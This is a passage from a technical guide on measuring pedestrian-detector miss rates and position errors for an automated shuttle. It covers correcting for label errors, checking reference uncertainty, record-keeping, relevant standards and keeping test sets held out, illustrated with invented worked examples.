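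That result needed a correlation of 0.995 between the two versions, which is much harder to achieve for rare misses. In the earlier invented comparison of 10,000 rebuilt crossings, the correlation between real and simulated misses is about 0.34, so unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by only about 12%. *Sim2Val* is therefore encouraging for distances and other continuous measurements, but it does not show that simulation can replace most of the real recordings needed to estimate a pedestrian miss rate.

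### When correction fails

All these corrections can go wrong if the detector and the reference share errors. The phantom-label formula assumes that the detector reports nothing at a phantom label. Suppose it falsely reports an object at half of them. With a true miss rate of 0.5% and 1% phantom labels, the measured rate is then about 1.0% instead of 1.5%, and subtracting the full 1% gives a corrected rate of zero. Testers can avoid this by counting in the audit how many phantom labels were counted as misses.

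Prediction-powered inference corrects for errors that the detector shares with the cheap labels, but not for errors it shares with the better method. If auditors use the same camera images as the labellers, a pedestrian too dark to see in those images is missing from both the result and the correction.

A correction can also fail when conditions differ between the audit and the test. Suppose phantom labels make up 0.5% of entries by day and 2% at night. If night entries make up 10% of the audit but half of the test, the phantom share is 0.65% in the audit and 1.25% in the test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% then has a measured rate of 1.74%. Correcting it with the audit's 0.65% gives 1.1%, and the detector wrongly fails. Testers should correct day and night separately, which requires auditing enough labels from each.

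Error rates can change with the detector as well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a Rogan–Gladen calibration for another model assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. That assumption could fail when the shuttle's detector is updated. If the new detector comes from the same model that suggested the labels, it will probably share more of the labels' mistakes than the old one did. Checking a random sample of the new detector's hits and misses would show whether the old error rates still apply.

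Correction is hardest when the failure is much rarer than the errors in the labels. Suppose the shuttle's limit were 1 miss in 10,000 and 1% of the labels were still phantoms. Testers would have to audit about 16 million labels to estimate the phantom share with a standard error of a quarter of that limit.

Checking every apparent miss takes far less work, but the checks must be extremely accurate. Among 100,000 entries, a detector at the limit would produce about 10 real misses and 1,000 false ones. If the auditors mistook 1% of the phantoms behind those false misses for real people, they would add 10 misses and double the measured rate.

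Another approach is to test sensors individually. A single sensor may be allowed far more misses than the whole system, so mistakes in the labels matter less in its test. In *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) derive requirements for individual sensors and combine evidence from field tests, proving grounds and simulation, which they argue could make the testing effort feasible. However, calculating the whole system's miss rate from those results requires knowing how often its sensors fail together.

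## Recording the oracle's error with the results

A corrected miss rate of 0.5% depends on an audit's estimate of how many labels were phantoms. If a test report contains only the 0.5%, nobody can repeat the calculation or update it if a later audit finds more phantoms. Testers therefore need to store the oracle's error with the results, recording some figures with every measurement and others for the whole test campaign.

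### What to store with each measurement

Each reference position needs a value, an uncertainty, a time stamp and the status of the reference. In the invented shuttle test, one entry might be a distance of 40.06 m with a standard uncertainty of 0.09 m, a time to the nearest millisecond, and the status "centimetre-accurate satellite position". A few seconds later, under a tree, the status might be "inertial unit only". If testers store only an average uncertainty for the day, they can't later exclude the readings taken under the tree.

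Each label's status should show whether a person drew the box, a person accepted a model's suggestion, or software interpolated the box between frames. If an audit later finds that annotators accepted too many of the model's suggestions, the team will know which labels to recheck.

The entry also has to label the uncertainty as standard or expanded. If a reader mistakes a recorded expanded uncertainty of 0.18 m for a standard uncertainty, they will double the guard band and accept only position errors below 0.14 m, instead of 0.32 m.

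Testers should also keep the detector's complete object lists, including each object's confidence. They can't tell from the verdicts alone what a different matching threshold would have changed.

### What to store once per campaign

The campaign record lists the instruments and their calibration dates, the labelling policy and its version, the audit results, the matching rules, the exclusions and the share of inconclusive cases. If the team used a simulator, the record also needs the simulator's version and validated domain.

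The record of exclusions should list the excluded areas, the number of objects removed, and the stage at which testers removed them. Hoss points out that testers can remove an object from the reference data, from the count of hits and misses, or from a later evaluation. The stage matters because if they delete a pedestrian from the reference data, a reviewer can't see whether the detector found her.

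Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, list the French research project PRISSMA's requirements for reference data in automated transport. The data must have a known uncertainty, be traceable to a recognised standard or calibration process, and give consistent results when different operators or annotators repeat the work. Human labels also need a record of who drew each one. If an audit finds, for example, that one annotator skipped people sitting on benches, the team can first recheck the recordings that annotator labelled.

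### Checking whether a stated uncertainty is realistic

Brahmi and colleagues require a reference to provide an estimate of its own uncertainty, but this helps only if the estimate is right. Testers can check it by counting how often the reference's 95% intervals contain the value from a better measurement.

Suppose the shuttle's reference has a stated standard uncertainty of 9 cm, so its intervals extend 18 cm either way. A surveyor measures the positions of a light barrier and a dummy, so the testers know the shuttle's distance from the dummy to within about 1 cm each time it breaks the beam. Over several weeks they make 200 passes, and the surveyed distance lies inside the stated interval in 160 of them, or 80%.

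Chance can't explain this result, because the 95% Wilson interval for 160 out of 200 is 74% to 85%. A check with only 20 passes could easily have missed the problem, since a reference whose intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time would still succeed on 18 or more passes in about one check out of five. Taking 200 readings during one pass wouldn't help much either, because satellite errors change slowly and neighbouring readings share them.

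The direction of the 40 failures helps to explain them. If about 20 reference distances are too long and 20 too short, the reference scatters more than it should. Under a normal distribution, 80% of errors lie within 1.28 standard deviations, so the real standard uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{18 \text{ cm}}{1.28} \approx 14 \text{ cm}$$

or about 1.56 times the stated one. If nearly all 40 errors have the same sign, a bias is more likely. A constant error of about 10 cm, combined with the stated scatter of 9 cm, would also make the intervals hold 80% of the time. Testers should then find the offset and remove it, because a wider interval would still have its centre in the wrong place.

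They should also look at where the failures occurred. If 120 of the passes were in the open and 80 were beside a building, the intervals might have held 114 times in the open (95%) and 46 times beside the building (58%). The stated 9 cm would then be right in the open, but the figure beside the building should be about 23 cm. Using 14 cm everywhere would overstate the error in the open and understate it beside the building.

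The better measurement also has an error. If the surveyed distance had a standard uncertainty of 5 cm, the intervals for a reference with a correctly stated uncertainty of 9 cm would appear to contain the true distance only 92% of the time. Testers can allow for this by combining the two uncertainties in quadrature before drawing the intervals.

The record should give the width of the reference's uncertainty intervals as well as how often they contained the true value. A reference with a stated uncertainty of 1 m for every reading would almost always be right, but it would be useless for checking a 0.5 m limit.

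Testers can similarly check the "soft labels" that Penquitt and colleagues derived from annotators' answers. Among boxes with a pedestrian probability near 0.8, about 80% should contain pedestrians according to a better source.

If the wider scatter applies everywhere, the testers can rescore old results from their stored measurements. In the earlier test of 1,000 approaches, the pass mark would fall from 0.32 m to 0.22 m and the fail mark would rise from 0.68 m to 0.78 m.

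| Standard uncertainty of the reference | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cm, as stated | 714 | 23 | 263 |
| 14 cm, as measured | 537 | 9 | 454 |

The estimated share of approaches with a true error above 0.5 m falls from 8% to 6%, because the reference now accounts for more of the measured scatter. Understating the reference's uncertainty had made individual verdicts look too certain and the detector look worse than it was.

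### A filled-in record

The following record is for an invented campaign with the shuttle. Under the test plan, up to 10% of approaches could have position errors above 0.5 m, and up to 30% could be inconclusive.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | By day, in dry weather and in rain up to 8 mm per hour, the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 adults at 40 m and places at least 90% of them within 0.5 m |
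| System | Detector 4.2 with the shuttle's own sensors; confidence threshold 0.4 |
| Result for misses | 50 of 9,900 pedestrians, or 0.5%; upper end 0.9%. **Pass** |
| Result for position | 1,000 approaches to a dummy: 537 pass, 9 fail, 454 inconclusive (45%). **Incomplete** |
| Position reference | Satellite and inertial units on shuttle and dummy; last calibration 2 March 2026; stated uncertainty 9 cm, measured uncertainty 14 cm (160 of 200 intervals held) |
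| Labels | Release 5, policy version 3.1; human annotators without suggestions from a model |
| Label audit | Thermal camera and drone. Of 150 apparent misses, 100 were phantom labels. Of 3,000 apparent hits, none was wrong. Of 4,000 pedestrians in fully searched scenes, the labels omitted 8, and the detector found all 8 |
| Matching | One to one by the Hungarian algorithm; centres less than 2 m apart; one frame per pedestrian, the one nearest to 40 m; positions dated to the moment of sensing |
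| Exclusions | 212 hidden pedestrians, left out after matching |
| Simulator | Version 7.3; validated for misses only, from dry daylight to rain of 8 mm per hour. Simulated miss rate at 6 mm per hour: 0.46%, or 0.71% with the allowance for the gap |
| Stored files | Object lists from detector and reference; scoring software 2.3; log of changes to the plan (none) |

The upper end of 0.9% combines three sources of uncertainty. Chance variation could put the rate as high as 0.67%. Undiscovered errors among the apparent hits could add 0.13 percentage points, and pedestrians whom both the labels and the detector missed could add 0.10. Adding all three is cautious, because they are unlikely to reach their limits together.

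The position test is incomplete because more than 30% of the approaches were inconclusive, but engineers can already study the nine clear failures.

### The same result reported badly

Suppose the team instead reported that it had tested the detector against ground truth on 10,000 pedestrians, in daylight and rain, and that the detector missed only 0.5% and placed 98% within 0.5 m. The percentages would be arithmetically correct, but a reviewer could no longer check what they mean.

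The 98% comes from dividing 537 passes by the 546 approaches that received a firm verdict. The reviewer can't see that another 454 had no verdict, or that the best estimate of the share within 0.5 m is about 94%. The reviewer also can't tell from the phrase "ground truth" that the position result came from satellite receivers and a dummy, while the miss rate came from labels on real pedestrians.

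The 0.5% miss rate looks like a raw count, although the labels on their own gave 1.5%. Without the audit, the reviewer can't tell whether the team removed phantom labels or just awkward cases. The reviewer also can't see that the team excluded 212 hidden pedestrians. If the reviewer thinks the detector should have kept track of those pedestrians, and it missed 60 of them, the miss rate becomes 110 out of 10,112, or 1.1%, and the detector fails. With the full record, the reviewer can ask for those 212 results, which the team kept because it excluded the pedestrians only after matching.

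"Rain" could mean drizzle or a downpour, real or simulated. The summary also omits the version of the labels, so if the miss rate changes next year, nobody will be able to tell whether the change came from the detector or the reference.

A short summary can still include the uncertainty in the results. The team could write that, according to audited labels, the detector missed 0.5% of 9,900 pedestrians, with an upper bound of 0.9%, and that the position test was incomplete because 45% of approaches were inconclusive.

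### What standards and formats require

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to build a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. The scope of the current third edition (UL, 2023) includes the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased test data and of imprecise simulation models. Manufacturers have to consider these problems and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to eliminate them. A shuttle maker with 1% phantom labels should therefore explain how its miss rate accounts for them.

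UL also lists tool qualification and data integrity among the topics that a safety case must address. Hoss and colleagues, who reviewed the version of UL 4600 put to a vote before publication, write that it largely leaves manufacturers to decide how to test a perception system. The standard's current scope excludes how long to keep records, which UL treats as a legal and policy matter.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is the first edition of the specification ISO/PAS 8800. Its clause on data covers a dataset's safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A separate part compares virtual with physical testing. These headings are an obvious place for a manufacturer to argue that its labels are good enough for a test, but they don't indicate how many wrong labels are acceptable.

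ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a working camera fails to register a pedestrian in low sun. Hoss and colleagues examined its predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448, which was written for driver assistance. It required developers to identify conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour and listed aspects of perception to test, but didn't specify how to test them. ISO published the full standard in 2022, after their review, so the review doesn't show what the current edition requires of reference data.

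A file format could at least make the record easier to exchange. ASAM (2021), an automotive standards association, lists OpenLABEL 1.0.0 as the current version of its format for labels on sensor data. The concept paper that preceded the standard included places for the annotator, the file version, time stamps for each sensor, and the conversions between coordinate systems. One of its examples marks a vehicle position as "interpolated", the kind of status that should be recorded with a reference measurement.

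People can use the format without filling in these fields. The software library raillabel, which handles railway labels in this format, requires only the format version as metadata, and an example file from the labelling company Kognic contains no other metadata. Under the concept paper, testers can attach their own numbers to a box, including an uncertainty, but they have to agree with the recipient on its name and whether it is standard or expanded. ASAM is also still working on links between files. It scheduled a workshop for August 2026 on referring to the same objects in OpenLABEL and in OSI, its format for recorded and simulated sensor data.

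Régnier and colleagues are more explicit about reference quality. They require the supplier to justify the accuracy of the reference in relation to the system's performance, and to identify what is missing from the data. They also require checking whether annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier work. But these requirements are a research project's proposal, and its annex still marks part of the procedure for approving annotations as "TBD".

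### Keeping the reference and the record up to date

A bracket can loosen after the reference is calibrated, so an old calibration certificate doesn't show that the reference is still accurate. Before each session, testers can park the shuttle on a surveyed mark with the dummy 40.00 m ahead and log the difference between the reference and the surveyed distance. Suppose these differences normally have a standard deviation of 3 cm, and six weekly checks give +1, 0, +2, +3, +5 and +5 cm. Each value is within the normal range of ±6 cm, but the last three average +4.3 cm. The standard deviation for an average of three is only 1.7 cm, so the reference is probably drifting.

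A check with the shuttle parked can't reveal a timing error, so the routine should also include a pass through the light barrier. If both checks are repeated at the end of the day and one fails, only the data recorded since the last good check are in doubt.

Labelling can drift too, as annotators develop habits or new people join. To check for this, a team can have annotators relabel some of the same recordings every few months, without telling them, and compare the labels. Régnier and colleagues add that teams should update the annotation guide whenever the annotation tool changes.

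When the labels change, old results are no longer comparable with new ones. Suppose last year's detector had a miss rate of 1.2% on the old labels, and this year's has 0.9% on corrected labels. Testers then score last year's stored object lists against the corrected labels and get 0.8%, which shows that the new detector is worse and that the apparent improvement came from the labels. To make this comparison possible, the team should number each release of the labels and never overwrite an old one.

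A new simulator version takes more work because it produces new sensor data. Stored object lists describe the old data, so testers have to keep the old detector and run it on the new data. They also have to repeat the comparison with real recordings before relying on the old validated domain, even if the new version changes only the lighting.

Finally, developers can unintentionally tune a detector to the oracle. Hoss and colleagues warn that this may happen when a team evaluates successive versions on the same test set. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of the shuttle's detector on the same 10,000 pedestrians. All 20 have a true miss rate of 1.1%, but their measured rates vary independently by chance. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 0.9%, so that version will pass although it is no better than the others. Engineers who can see each supposed failure may also train the detector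 to reproduce the labels' mistakes.

Régnier and colleagues propose keeping the final test data secret from the supplier and changing them regularly so that developers don't get to know them. They also require the test data to be independent of the training data, meaning that no data appear in both. This is a minimum requirement, since it would allow two recordings of the same woman on the same crossing, made a minute apart, to be used one for training and the other for testing.

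Engineers still need to see failures to fix them, so a team can give them one fully documented set for daily work and reserve another for release decisions. The engineers see only the overall result on the reserved set, and the team records how many versions it has tried on it. Régnier and colleagues also want an independent party to be able to repeat an evaluation with the same data and get the same result, so someone other than the developer has to hold the reserved recordings, the labels and the scoring software.
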